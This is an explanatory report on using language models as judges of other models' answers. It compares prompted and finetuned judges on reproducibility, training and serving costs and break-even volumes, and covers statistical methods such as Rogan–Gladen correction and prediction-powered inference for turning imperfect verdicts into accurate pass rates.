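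Prompted judges have this problem too. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade political even-handedness and checked its grades against those of Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, and Amazon will retire Opus 4.1 on 8 January 2027 and Sonnet 4.5 on 8 April 2027. The models may last longer with other providers, but an outsider who wants to repeat the study has limited time. OpenAI's *Deprecations* also lists a shutdown date of 30 November 2026 for its hosted evaluation platform, which runs prompted graders.

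Reproducibility is a reason to use open weights more than a reason to finetune. *MCPVerse* used QwQ-32B with a prompt as its judge, and anyone who has the weights, prompt and settings can run that judge again. Outsiders could not check the results of the finetuned judge J1 as of August 2026, because its developers had not released the weights.

When a provider retires a closed model, replacing a judge finetuned on it takes more work than replacing a prompted one. A prompted judge's owner can give the same prompt to the next model and check a sample of its verdicts, and may well get a better judge. Replacing a finetuned judge means finding another model that accepts finetuning, then training and testing it. Microsoft gives owners more time to do this by running finetuned models for a year after it retires their base models.

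Singh and colleagues found that a judge that never changes falls somewhat behind judges trained on newer generators' answers. Using the same judge for years keeps a benchmark's scores comparable, but they may become less accurate. One solution is to keep the old weights, introduce a new judge when necessary, and grade some answers with both.

### How much does access explain?

Access can't be the main reason that finetuned judges are rare, because open-weight models were available throughout. Papadatos and Freedman's faulty judge was Llama-2-7B-chat. They had its weights and thousands of labelled reviews, but chose to change the prompt rather than finetune the model. The method was also publicly known, since PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus all appeared in 2023.

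Later evidence supports this. In the larger healthcare review, more studies used Llama models as judges than trained a judge, and OpenAI and Tencent prompted their judges rather than training them, even though they had full access to their own models.

People who build AI products give a similar account. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, as arguing that a few companies with specialist teams are training models more than ever while everyone else works on prompts, tools and tests. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant, says that finetuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives. Both describe teams that could finetune a model but decided against it, although neither is talking about judges specifically, and Arize benefits when customers spend their effort on testing instead of training.

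Access has a larger indirect effect, because the base model matters at least as much as the training data and outsiders can't finetune the strongest bases. On JudgeBench, a prompted o3-mini scored far higher than a finetuned Llama-3.1-70B, so a team choosing between those two would sensibly take o3-mini. If the team could also finetune o3-mini, the result might be better still, but no published test in this comparison shows by how much.

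The restrictions matter most when a judge needs the reasoning ability of the strongest models and a prompt alone isn't good enough, such as when finding subtle errors in long technical answers. They matter least for comparing answers with a reference, a task on which a 4-billion-parameter open-weight model can already beat a closed model.

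## What does a finetuned judge cost to build, run and renew?

A team can train a small judge for a few hundred dollars in computing and labels from a teacher model, so the cost of training alone rarely explains why people prompt a model instead. The larger costs are usually staff time to build the judge and hardware to run it. A team recovers these costs only if it needs enough verdicts, often hundreds of thousands, before cheaper prompted models surpass the judge.

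The costs of labels, training compute and engineering time are fixed, however many verdicts the judge gives. Serving costs depend on use, and retraining repeats some of the fixed costs.

### Labels

Verdicts from a teacher model are cheap. *How2Everything* (2026) describes a judge that checks how-to instructions for failures. Grading 7,000 examples with GPT-5 cost about $15, or $0.002 each. At that rate, the 73,000 GPT-5 verdicts used to finetune Qwen3-8B as the judge would have cost about $156. The finetuned judge agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5% of a separate test set and with the majority of human labellers on 80.5%.

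Labels with long explanations cost more. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces TIR-Judge, which uses tools while it reasons. One version was trained on 10,000 examples generated with Gemini 2.5 for about $130, or 1.3 cents each.

Human labels are far more expensive. Jain and colleagues needed an estimated 200 hours to label roughly 5,000 comments on students' programs. At an assumed $50 an hour, that is $10,000, or $2 a comment. A GPT-5 verdict on the how-to instructions cost about a thousandth as much. Testing a prompted judge also takes human labels, but only hundreds of them.

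Cheap labels can also be inaccurate. *RankJudge* finetuned Qwen3.5-4B separately on three equally large sets of conversation pairs, grouped by how difficult a panel of judges had found them. A human check had shown that wrong and ambiguous labels were concentrated among the hardest pairs. The model trained on the easiest set scored more than twice as high as the one trained on the hardest. Some of that gap may come from difficulty itself, since a small model may learn little from pairs it can't follow, but the result suggests that a team should check the labels on its hardest pairs before paying for more.

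### Training compute

Papers on finetuned judges report computing needs from under one GPU-hour (one graphics card running for an hour) to several hundred. *Our Own Jev* (2026) describes two decision models that a team built in-house as judges. *REAL* (2026) presents a reinforcement learning method for judges that give scores, and compares its computing needs with those of Prometheus 2.

| Judge | Size | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
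|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Own Jev*, small | 4B | 0.7 | $2 |
| *Our Own Jev*, large | 27B | 4.5 | $11 |
| TIR-Judge, with teacher examples | 8B | 88 | $210 |
| *REAL*, small | 7B | 100 | $260 |
| TIR-Judge, without a teacher | 8B | 232 | $690 |
| *REAL*, large | 32B | 500 | $1,300 |
| Prometheus 2 | 7B | 800 | $1,900 |

TIR-Judge's developers estimated its costs themselves. The other costs are based on older prices of $2.40 to $2.59 an hour for an A100 card from Together AI, which rents out AI hardware. They also assume that *Our Own Jev* used A100s for training as well as for serving. Reinforcement learning is expensive because the judge writes many judgments during training. It took 23 of the 29 hours that TIR-Judge trained on eight cards without a teacher. The figures probably leave out failed runs and trials of different settings, so a team will probably pay for more than one run.

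Hosted services charge for training by the token. Together AI's *Pricing* multiplies the number of tokens in the training set by the number of passes through it, then adds any tokens used for validation. The minimum charge for most models is $4. A team that makes three passes through 100,000 examples of 1,500 tokens each would train on 450 million tokens. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists Qwen3-8B at $0.44 per million training tokens, so the job would cost $198. The same job would cost $332 with gpt-oss-120b, $1,846 with Qwen3.8-27B and $14,400 with Kimi-K3.1-Pro, one of the largest open-weight models. Although gpt-oss-120b is larger than Qwen3.8-27B, it is cheaper because it uses only about 5 billion of its 120 billion parameters for each token.

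Closed models cost much more to train. According to OpenAI's *Pricing*, its remaining finetuning customers pay $25 per million tokens for GPT-4.1, so the same job would cost $11,250.

### Low-rank adaptation

Hosted training is affordable partly because of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which cuts costs by reducing the hardware needed (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The hosted training service Tinker uses LoRA for every model.

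Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Ordinary finetuning adjusts every number. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million weights. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, they contain 131,072 weights in total, or 0.8% as many. The rank, 16 here, limits how complicated the change to W can be. B starts as all zeros, so the judge is identical to its base model when training begins.

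LoRA mainly saves memory. For each weight it trains, a common setup stores the weight, a more precise copy, its gradient and two running averages of past gradients, about 16 bytes in all. Training every weight of an 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes 128 gigabytes, more than an 80-gigabyte card can hold. With LoRA, the frozen weights take two bytes each, or 16 gigabytes, and the small trained matrices add only about a gigabyte, which leaves room on one card for the rest of the calculation. LoRA reduces computation less, by about a third, because every example still has to pass forward and backward through the whole model.

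LoRA also makes a finetuned judge easy to move. RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide from Stanford, points out that a team can train on Together AI's hardware, download the small matrices as an "adapter" file, and run the judge on its own cluster. But an adapter works only with the base model it was trained on.

### Engineering time

Someone has to collect the examples, check the labels, compare training settings, test the judge and keep it running. Judge papers tend to report GPU-hours but not the hours people worked, so any figure for labor cost here is an assumption. At $100 an hour, a 40-hour week of work costs $4,000, which is more than any training run in the table.

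Building a prompted judge also takes time, so the labor cost of finetuning should include only the extra hours. A fixed cost of $3,000 might consist of $150 for teacher labels, $200 for training and about 26 extra hours of work. This estimate is optimistic for a team that has never trained a model.

### Serving and idle hardware

A self-hosted judge is cheap per verdict only if its hardware is busy, because a rented card costs the same whether or not it is grading anything. If h is the price of the hardware per hour, m is the number of verdicts it can give in an hour, and u is the fraction of the time it is busy, then the serving cost per verdict is

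c_f = h / (m × u)

The small judge in *Our Own Jev* can grade about 20,400 recorded sessions an hour on an A100. If the GPU costs $2.40 an hour, each verdict costs $0.00012 when the GPU is always busy, $0.0005 when it is busy about a quarter of the time, and $0.006 when it is busy 2% of the time. The strong prompted judge in the same study also cost about $0.006 per verdict.

In the study's test, the card sat idle 84% of the time. The judge needed only 2.9 minutes to grade 1,000 sessions, but the test took 18.1 minutes because the program sent one request at a time over a network. Sending requests in batches from a nearby machine would remove most of the delay.

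Idle time matters less when a team can grade everything at once and then shut the machine down. Grading the study's full collection of 148,000 records would take the small judge about seven A100-hours, or $17, compared with three days and $1,000 for the prompted judge. A judge that monitors a live service has to stay on overnight, and Together AI bills by the minute until the customer stops the endpoint. One A100 running for a 30-day month at $2.40 an hour costs $1,728. At 100,000 verdicts a month, that is 1.7 cents each, nearly three times the price of the prompted judge.

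A team with several judges can keep its hardware busier by having the judges share it. Together AI lets customers attach several LoRA adapters to one deployment and choose one for each request, so a factuality judge and a safety judge can use the same GPU if they share a base model.

OpenAI charges for finetuned models by the token, so customers don't pay for idle hardware, but the rates are higher than for the original models. A finetuned GPT-4.1 costs $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, against $2 and $8 without finetuning. Finetuning doubles the price of GPT-4.1 mini. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) estimates that grading one turn of a business assistant costs $0.014, for about 3,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens. The estimate uses rates of $3 and $12, which match those for finetuned GPT-4.1; at the ordinary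 rates it would be $0.009. Finetuning GPT-4.1 therefore saves money only if the judge replaces a more expensive model or needs a much shorter prompt.

### The price of prompting

Laddha and colleagues write the cost of a prompted judge as

C = N × (αB_in + βB)

N is the number of verdicts, B_in and B are the numbers of input and output tokens per verdict, and α and β are the prices of input and output tokens. At OpenAI's September 2026 prices, each verdict for the business assistant above would cost $0.05 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.0011 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Both models are half price for customers who can wait for results.

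Users can reduce the price further by asking for shorter outputs and storing the instructions for reuse. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a grader that checks three criteria per call, returns only verdicts, and stores the repeated part of the prompt. OpenAI charges a tenth of its usual input price for stored text. If 2,000 of Luna's 3,000 input tokens were stored and the judge wrote only ten tokens, the price would fall from $0.0011 to about $0.00025, ignoring the small charge for storing the text the first time. Short outputs also make a finetuned judge cheaper to run, and it may not need the instructions at all.

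Using a small general model is another way to save money. *RankJudge* also compares what its 21 general models cost as judges. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the flawed turn and names the type of flaw. The open-weight Gemma-4-31b cost $0.0023 per pair, less than a tenth of the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge in the test. Gemma scored 1,695 on the study's rating scale and Gemini scored 1,959, which means that Gemma would be right about 18% of the time on a pair that Gemini judges correctly half the time. Gemma still outranked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b cost even less than Gemma but ranked second from last.

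Even smaller models may be enough when the judge has a reference answer. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, gave the right verdict 88.2% of the time using at most ten output tokens. Such a model costs as much to run as a finetuned judge of the same size, and nothing to train. Much of the saving that people attribute to finetuning therefore comes from using a small model, and finetuning is worth paying for only if the small model isn't accurate enough without it.

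### The break-even volume

Let F be the fixed cost of a finetuned judge, c_f its price per verdict and c_p the price per verdict of prompting. N verdicts cost Nc_p with a prompted judge and F + Nc_f with a finetuned one. The two are equal when

N = F / (c_p − c_f)

With F = $3,000, c_p = $0.005 and c_f = $0.0005, each verdict saves $0.0045, so the team breaks even after about 667,000 verdicts. If c_f is equal to or higher than c_p, the team never breaks even.

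The result depends heavily on which prompted judge the team would otherwise use. The next table keeps F and c_f the same and takes c_p from published tests. Three of the prices and the price for gpt-oss-20b come from *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation* (2025), which tested models as judges of how thorough software tests are.

| Prompted judge | Material | Price per verdict | Break-even volume |
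|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | Software tests | $0.079 | 38,000 |
| GPT-4.1 | Software tests | $0.015 | 204,000 |
| Strong judge in *Our Own Jev* | Recorded sessions | $0.0063 | 520,000 |
| Gemma-4-31b | Long conversations | $0.0023 | 1.7 million |
| GPT-5 | How-to instructions | $0.0021 | 1.8 million |
| GPT-4o mini | Software tests | $0.0010 | 5.9 million |
| gpt-oss-20b | Software tests | $0.00045 | None |

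The volumes are only rough, because the texts differ in length and a finetuned judge would also cost more on longer ones. But their range is wide enough to show that comparing a finetuned judge with the most expensive prompted model can be misleading. On software tests, GPT-4o mini made slightly smaller errors than GPT-5 at high effort and cost 78 times less. A team that calculated a finetuned judge's savings against GPT-5 would overlook that it could already cut its costs by prompting GPT-4o mini.

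### Falling prices

The formula assumes constant prices, but prompting keeps getting cheaper for users who switch to newer models. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $0.005 verdict would cost about $0.0004 a year later, less than the finetuned judge's $0.0005.

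The finetuned judge would then have less than a year to pay for itself. If the price of prompting after t years is 0.005 × 13^(−t), it reaches $0.0005 after about 11 months. Because the savings per verdict shrink over that period, the team would need about 190,000 verdicts a month, or 2.1 million in total, to recover $3,000. This total is three times what it would need at constant prices.

The finetuned judge's own cost could fall too, as hardware gets cheaper or the team moves to a smaller base model. Cheaper hardware alone won't keep up with the falling price of AI performance, which by Roodman and Bye's comparison has dropped six times faster than the price of computing. Moving to a smaller base model would mean training the judge again. Even if both costs fell 13-fold a year, each verdict would save less money every month. The judge's total future savings would equal only about five months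 of savings at today's prices, and the team would still need about 140,000 verdicts a month.

For many judges, prices may fall more slowly than the 13-fold rate. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. A simple grading task that older models could already do is closer to the second case. At that rate, $0.005 would fall to $0.0011 in a year, still twice the finetuned judge's price. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a rate of five- to tenfold a year, which would lower the price to between $0.001 and $0.0005. These estimates come from benchmarks of abilities such as maths, science and chess, not from grading. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's work, pointed out that some of the fall may reflect AI companies selling at a loss.

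### Retraining

A finetuned judge gradually loses accuracy relative to one trained on newer generators' answers, so its owner may want to retrain it. If each renewal costs R, it has to pay for itself before the next one:

N = R / (c_p − c_f)

If a renewal costs $1,500, half the original cost, because the team can reuse its code and some of its labels, the savings from 333,000 verdicts would cover it at the starting prices. If the team renews the judge after six months and the price of prompting has fallen at the 13-fold rate, prompting costs $0.0014 and each verdict saves only $0.0009. The team would then need 1.7 million verdicts to recover the cost of the renewal, even if prices stopped falling that day. If they kept falling, prompting would become cheaper than the finetuned judge about five months later.

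Retraining can also mean changing base models. Thinking Machines retired 19 models from Tinker on 12 June 2026, including six Llama models and Qwen3-32B. Teams could no longer use Tinker to update adapters they had trained for those models.

### Comparison with real volumes

A single benchmark run is usually far too small to justify a finetuned judge. Grading the 652 pairs in RankJudge costs about $1.50 with Gemma-4-31b. RankJudge also found that a random tenth of the results gave almost the same ranking of judges, so a user could grade even fewer pairs. One pass over the 630 pairs of videos in *PlaylistEval* (2026) costs $82.21 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $1.69 with Gemma-4-E4B, a small open-weight model. These passes cost more because the judge has to read so much material. Even a free finetuned judge would have to replace Gemini for 37 passes to save $3,000.

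Some benchmarks are large enough for a finetuned judge to pay for itself. *GISTBench* (2026), which tests whether models can work out users' interests, needed about 760 H100 hours for a prompted Llama-3.3-70B to judge eight models. At $3.36 an hour, an older Together AI price, that is about $2,550. A finetuned judge that needed a tenth of the computing would save about $2,300 per evaluation and recover its cost in two.

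In production monitoring, the savings from a finetuned judge depend on how many verdicts a company needs. In the study of software tests, a service that needs 100,000 verdicts a month would pay $101 a month for GPT-4o mini. Even if a finetuned judge cost nothing to run, it would take two and a half years to recover the $3,000 spent building it. At 10 million verdicts a month and the prices in the worked example, the finetuned judge would save $1,500 a day and pay for itself in two days. A company with that volume could also keep its hardware busy.

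Reinforcement learning quickly uses a large number of verdicts. A run with 200 training steps, 512 questions per step and eight answers per question needs 819,200 verdicts, which is more than the break-even volume in the worked example. A slow judge can also delay the generator's training.

*DecomposeRL* (2026) directly compares prompted and trained judges in a project that trained a model to check claims by asking questions about them. With a prompted 32-billion-parameter judge, one run took 120 hours on two H100s, or 240 GPU-hours. Eight trained judges with 400 million parameters each did the same job in 48 GPU-hours, after 24 GPU-hours of training. With the smaller judges, the resulting model's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.8% on familiar data and by about one point on two unfamiliar tests. Each run saves 192 GPU-hours, so the first run more than makes up for the time spent training the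 judges. If the full fixed cost were $3,000, the savings from five runs would cover it at $3.36 per GPU-hour.

The saving can be much smaller when the prompted judge is efficient. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), adding a prompted gpt-oss-120b to grade each search step increased a run from 8.8 hours on four GPUs to 11.7 hours on five. The extra 23 GPU-hours would cost about $80 at the same price. A finetuned judge could save at most $80 a run, so it would need at least 38 runs to recover $3,000.

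## What else can be done with the labelled examples?

A few hundred human-labelled examples are enough to test a judge, improve its prompt and correct its totals, whereas finetuning usually takes thousands. A team needs some of the labels to measure how often any judge is wrong. The best use of the rest depends on whether the team needs reliable verdicts on individual answers or only a reliable pass rate for each generator.

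### Better prompts

The easiest way to use labels is to find the judge's mistakes and rewrite the prompt, as Papadatos and Freedman did when they replaced the letters A and B. Longer instructions can make a surprising difference. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) had four small open-weight models rate a shopping chatbot's replies for bias, toxicity and personalization. They tested each model with a short rubric and with the full guideline that the human raters had used. They measured agreement with people on a scale like kappa, on which a negative score means systematic disagreement.

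On toxicity, the full guideline helped all four models. Qwen 3.5 9B went from −0.40 to 0.76, and Llama 3.1 8B from −0.54 to 0.64. Reversing Llama's original ratings would have raised its score to 0.39, so it had partly applied the scale backwards. A person could have spotted this by looking at twenty labelled examples. On bias and personalization, the longer instructions helped some models and hurt others, so a team has to check against its labels whether more detail helps.

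Worked examples in the prompt are less dependable. They made early finetuned judges worse. The prompted judges in Jain and colleagues' study of programming feedback had a complete worked example and instructions to reason step by step, but most still missed over three quarters of the invalid comments. *ALMA* (2024), which trains models with few human labels, tried prompting a base model with a few examples, found the result poor, and finetuned the judge instead.

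A program can also search for a good prompt. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) describes a search through 4,480 judge configurations, which differed in settings such as the model, the prompt and the temperature (the amount of randomness in the output). The search cost about $2,000, while testing every configuration by the methods of two popular benchmarks would have cost about $2 million.

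A search like this can easily overfit. With 200 labels, a judge whose true accuracy is 80% will often score 77% or 83% by luck, and the best of several thousand configurations will probably be one of the lucky ones. The judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, for example, did far worse outside the sample used to adjust its prompt. The team therefore has to choose the prompt on one set of labels and measure its accuracy on another.

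### Repeated verdicts and panels

Asking a judge for several verdicts takes no labels. A team can show it each pair in both orders and treat conflicting verdicts as a tie. This is still worthwhile for many models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar when the answers swapped places.

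Some of the variation is random. When Yagubyan repeated each comparison 50 times, an average of 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority. On average, a majority vote needed 11 verdicts to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. But the majority of all 50 can itself be wrong. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reversed the majority in a quarter of the cases tested.

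Voting raises accuracy a lot only if the voters make different mistakes. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five votes is right 94% of the time. Yang and colleagues model correlated errors by letting the judge's chance of being right vary from item to item, according to a beta distribution with parameters

α = a(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − a)(1/ρ − 1)

Here a is the judge's average accuracy and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two votes. If ρ is 0.7, five votes raise the accuracy of the 80% judge only to 81%. Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for repeated votes by MiniMax models on LLMBar. For Qwen3 models the correlation was at least 0.94, and going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

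Yang and colleagues found that panels of different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) cites a more favourable result from 2024, in which a panel of small models from different families matched human ratings better than one large judge, at a seventh of the cost. The two findings are compatible, since a panel can beat a particular large judge and still fall well short of what it would achieve with independent errors.

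Letting judges debate produced much bigger changes. When Qwen3-4B debated with the stronger GLM-5.1, the accuracy of their joint verdicts on LLMBar rose by 24 points to 89.7%. But GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% on its own, so the debate was no more accurate than using GLM-5.1 alone. The program also recorded "A" whenever it could not read a first-round verdict, and Yang and colleagues did not keep the logs needed to tell how often this happened.

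Jain and colleagues used panels of judges to estimate the share of valid comments from each generator. The worst single judge was off by as much as 17.6 percentage points, and a majority vote of 14 judges by as much as 14.8. Much of the panel's error came from missing verdicts. Repairing badly formatted outputs reduced the majority vote's largest error to 4.8 points, a far bigger improvement than adding judges had made. Letting any four judges veto a comment reduced it to 2.8 points, but the team needed human labels to choose that threshold.

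Panels can also pick out cases for people to check. Dussert proposes sending a case to a person when the judges disagree, because disagreement suggests the case is uncertain. This works for errors that at least one judge notices. In Jain and colleagues' study, all 14 judges missed about a quarter of the invalid comments, so a rule based on disagreement would not flag those.

### Finetuning on the same labels

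The fairest way to compare finetuning with the alternatives is to give each method the same labels. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) came close to this by using the same training data for each method. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, had to predict how a group of people would rate an answer, including how much they would disagree. The paper measured the distance between the predicted and real distributions of ratings on 14 tests, where 0 means the two are identical.

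| Method | What it changes | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | Nothing | 0.565 |
| Temperature scaling | How confident the ratings are | 0.476 |
| Dirichlet calibration | How the judge's ratings map to human ones | 0.377 |
| Human-residual steering | The model's internal activations at one layer | 0.352 |

With the same number of labels, finetuning with LoRA came modestly closer to the human ratings than steering did, but it trained about 88 times as many parameters. A simple remapping of the judge's scores achieved almost 90% of steering's improvement. Part of the remapping's gain may be less useful than it looks, because a formula can get closer to the human distribution just by making low scores as rare as they are in human ratings, without getting any better at telling good answers from bad ones.

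Janusko and colleagues tested soft prompts, which fall between prompting and finetuning. A soft prompt is a short series of trainable vectors that the model receives before the ordinary text. Training adjusts these vectors so that the model is more likely to give the human rating, without changing the model's weights. They used 32 vectors, or about 131,000 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B. They trained on 9,615 chatbot replies, each rated by three people, and tested on 1,941 others.

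Soft prompts beat the short rubric alone for all four models on all three criteria. The smallest model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, went from −0.75 to 0.74 on toxicity, nearly matching the 9B model with the full guideline. With soft prompts, the 9B model beat both GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra on every criterion. However, this comparison favours soft prompts because the two GPT models received only the short rubric, although the full guideline had greatly improved the open models' toxicity ratings. The team also reported, for each model and criterion, whichever of two soft prompts scored higher on the test set.

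Neither study shows how many labels finetuning needs to outperform prompting, because each reports results from only one training set. The sizes of successful training sets give a rough idea. Auto-J used about 4,400 examples, and *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (2025) describes a judge trained on 14,010. JudgePanel gained from as few as 200 examples in a new domain, but it had already learned to grade from thousands of others. A team with 300 labels and no trained judge to start from should probably use them for prompting and testing. The results from Janusko and colleagues suggest that training is worth trying for a team with 10,000 labels and a small model.

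A remapping is easier to redo than finetuning when the rubric, the domain or the base model changes. For example, the method in *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) needs only a small labelled set, not a new training run.

### Correcting the pass rate

If a team only wants to know how often a generator is right, it can leave the judge's mistakes alone and correct the total. Let p be the generator's true rate of correct answers, s the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and t the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. The judge passes a share s of the correct answers and wrongly passes a share 1 − t of the incorrect ones, so the observed pass rate is

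q = s·p + (1 − t)(1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives

q = (s + t − 1)p + (1 − t)

and therefore

p = (q + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The formula requires s + t to be greater than 1, which means the judge accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones.

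The factor s + t − 1 also determines how much of a real difference between two generators shows up in their pass rates. Suppose one generator is right 90% of the time and another 70%. With s = 0.96 and t = 0.25, roughly the rates of the better judges of programming feedback, the first passes 93.9% of the time and the second 89.7%, so the true gap of 20 points shrinks to 4.2. With s = t = 0.9, the measured gap would be 16 points. In both cases the formula recovers the true rates exactly if s and t are known.

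In practice the team has to estimate s and t from human labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others, which gives s = 0.87 and t = 0.97. The researchers could then use these values to correct its totals for 65,704 pairs. If it had labelled 10% of a large set similar, the corrected figure would be 8.1%.

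Any error in the estimates grows when the formula divides by s + t − 1. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

Var = [ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·t(1 − t)/m₀ + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s + t − 1)²

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge has graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers that people have labelled. The first term almost disappears if the judge grades enough answers, but the other two shrink only with more human labels. Lee and colleagues calculate that a 95% confidence interval narrower than ten points requires about 200 labels for a judge with s = 0.9 and t = 0.7 and an observed pass rate of 30%. A team can use its labels somewhat more efficiently by labelling a small sample first, then collecting more of whichever kind of answer contributes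 most to the uncertainty.

Sometimes the judge is not worth using. Suppose a generator is right 70% of the time and the team has labelled 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers. With s = 0.96 and t = 0.25, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 18 points, however many answers the judge grades. With s = t = 0.9, the margin is 5.6 points. Having people label 200 random answers instead would give a margin of 6.4 points, which is much better than with the weak judge and only slightly worse than with the good one.

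Lee and colleagues turn this comparison into a rule. When s and t are equal and there are many labels, the corrected judge beats human labels alone only if s and t are above about 85% and the generator's true rate is not too close to 0% or 100%. At s = t = 0.9, the true rate has to be between 17% and 83%. None of the seven prompted judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

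A finetuned judge also needs this correction, because finetuning reduces errors without eliminating them. A team that wants to filter out bad answers or use the verdicts as rewards needs better individual verdicts instead, which require a better prompt, a better model or training.

### Generators with different error rates

The formula is most useful when a team can measure s and t once and apply them to every new generator without collecting more labels. Jain and colleagues did this with a more complex version that estimates the error rates of all 14 judges together. With labels for five generators, it estimated a sixth generator's share of valid comments with an average error of 1.2 percentage points. With labels for one generator, it did about as well as the four-judge veto, and with none it was off by as much as 15.8 points. The improvement over the veto is smaller than these figures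 suggest, because 1.2 is the average of six errors and the veto's 2.8 is the largest of six. The labels for five generators also covered about 5,000 comments, which is enough to try training a small judge.

All this assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same from one generator to the next, but they may differ because some generators make subtler mistakes than others. Suppose a team measures s = 0.96 and t = 0.25 on generator A. Generator B is equally good, with 80% of its answers correct, but its mistakes are a little easier to spot, so the judge's t is 0.35 for B. A passes 91.8% of the time and B 89.8%. Using A's error rates for both, the formula correctly gives 80% for A but gives only 70.5% for B. Dividing by 0.21 has turned a two-point difference in pass rates into a false gap of almost ten points. With a better judge, for which s + t − 1 is 0.8, the same difference in pass rates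 would have produced a false gap of only 2.5 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case that was much worse. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro questions. In biology, s + t − 1 for one of the judges, Mistral Large, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so its verdicts on Gemma's answers were almost unrelated to the truth. The table shows the gap between the two generators in percentage points, where positive numbers favour Gemma.

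| Estimate, with Mistral Large as judge | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Formula with shared error rates | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Formula with separate error rates | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the raw pass rates favoured the wrong generator, and correcting them with shared error rates more than doubled the error. The corrected 95% interval ran from −49 to −19, so a reader would have confidently chosen the wrong generator. Measuring the error rates separately for each generator removed most of the bias, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53, too wide to show which generator was better. Even in maths, where the judge's quality did not differ clearly between the generators, using shared error rates made a near tie look like a win for Qwen.

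Fiedler recommends reporting s + t − 1 separately for each generator before sharing error rates between them. That check needs labels for each generator, so it reduces the labelling that sharing saves. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and allows them to vary between kinds of output, which helps if a team knows where its judge is weak.

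### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids the assumption of constant error rates by using human labels for the same generator that the team is evaluating. The judge grades a large number of the generator's answers, and people label a small random sample of them. The team then adds the average difference between human and judge on the sample to the judge's pass rate on the rest:

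p̂ = (judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers) + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers)

Suppose the judge passes 90% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. On 200 labelled answers, it passes 92% and people pass 84%, so its pass rate is eight points too high. Subtracting eight points from 90% gives an estimate that people would pass 82% of the unlabelled answers.

If the judge is poor, this difference is so noisy that the team would do better with the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore adds a weight λ:

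p̂ = (human pass rate on the labelled answers) + λ(judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers)

With λ = 1 this is the same estimate as before, and with λ = 0 it leaves out the judge and gives 84%. The team chooses λ to minimise the variance, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero. With the best λ and a large sample, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen formula, especially with weak judges. In Fiedler's own tests PPI++ was the most reliable method, although in biology it exaggerated Gemma's lead by ten points.

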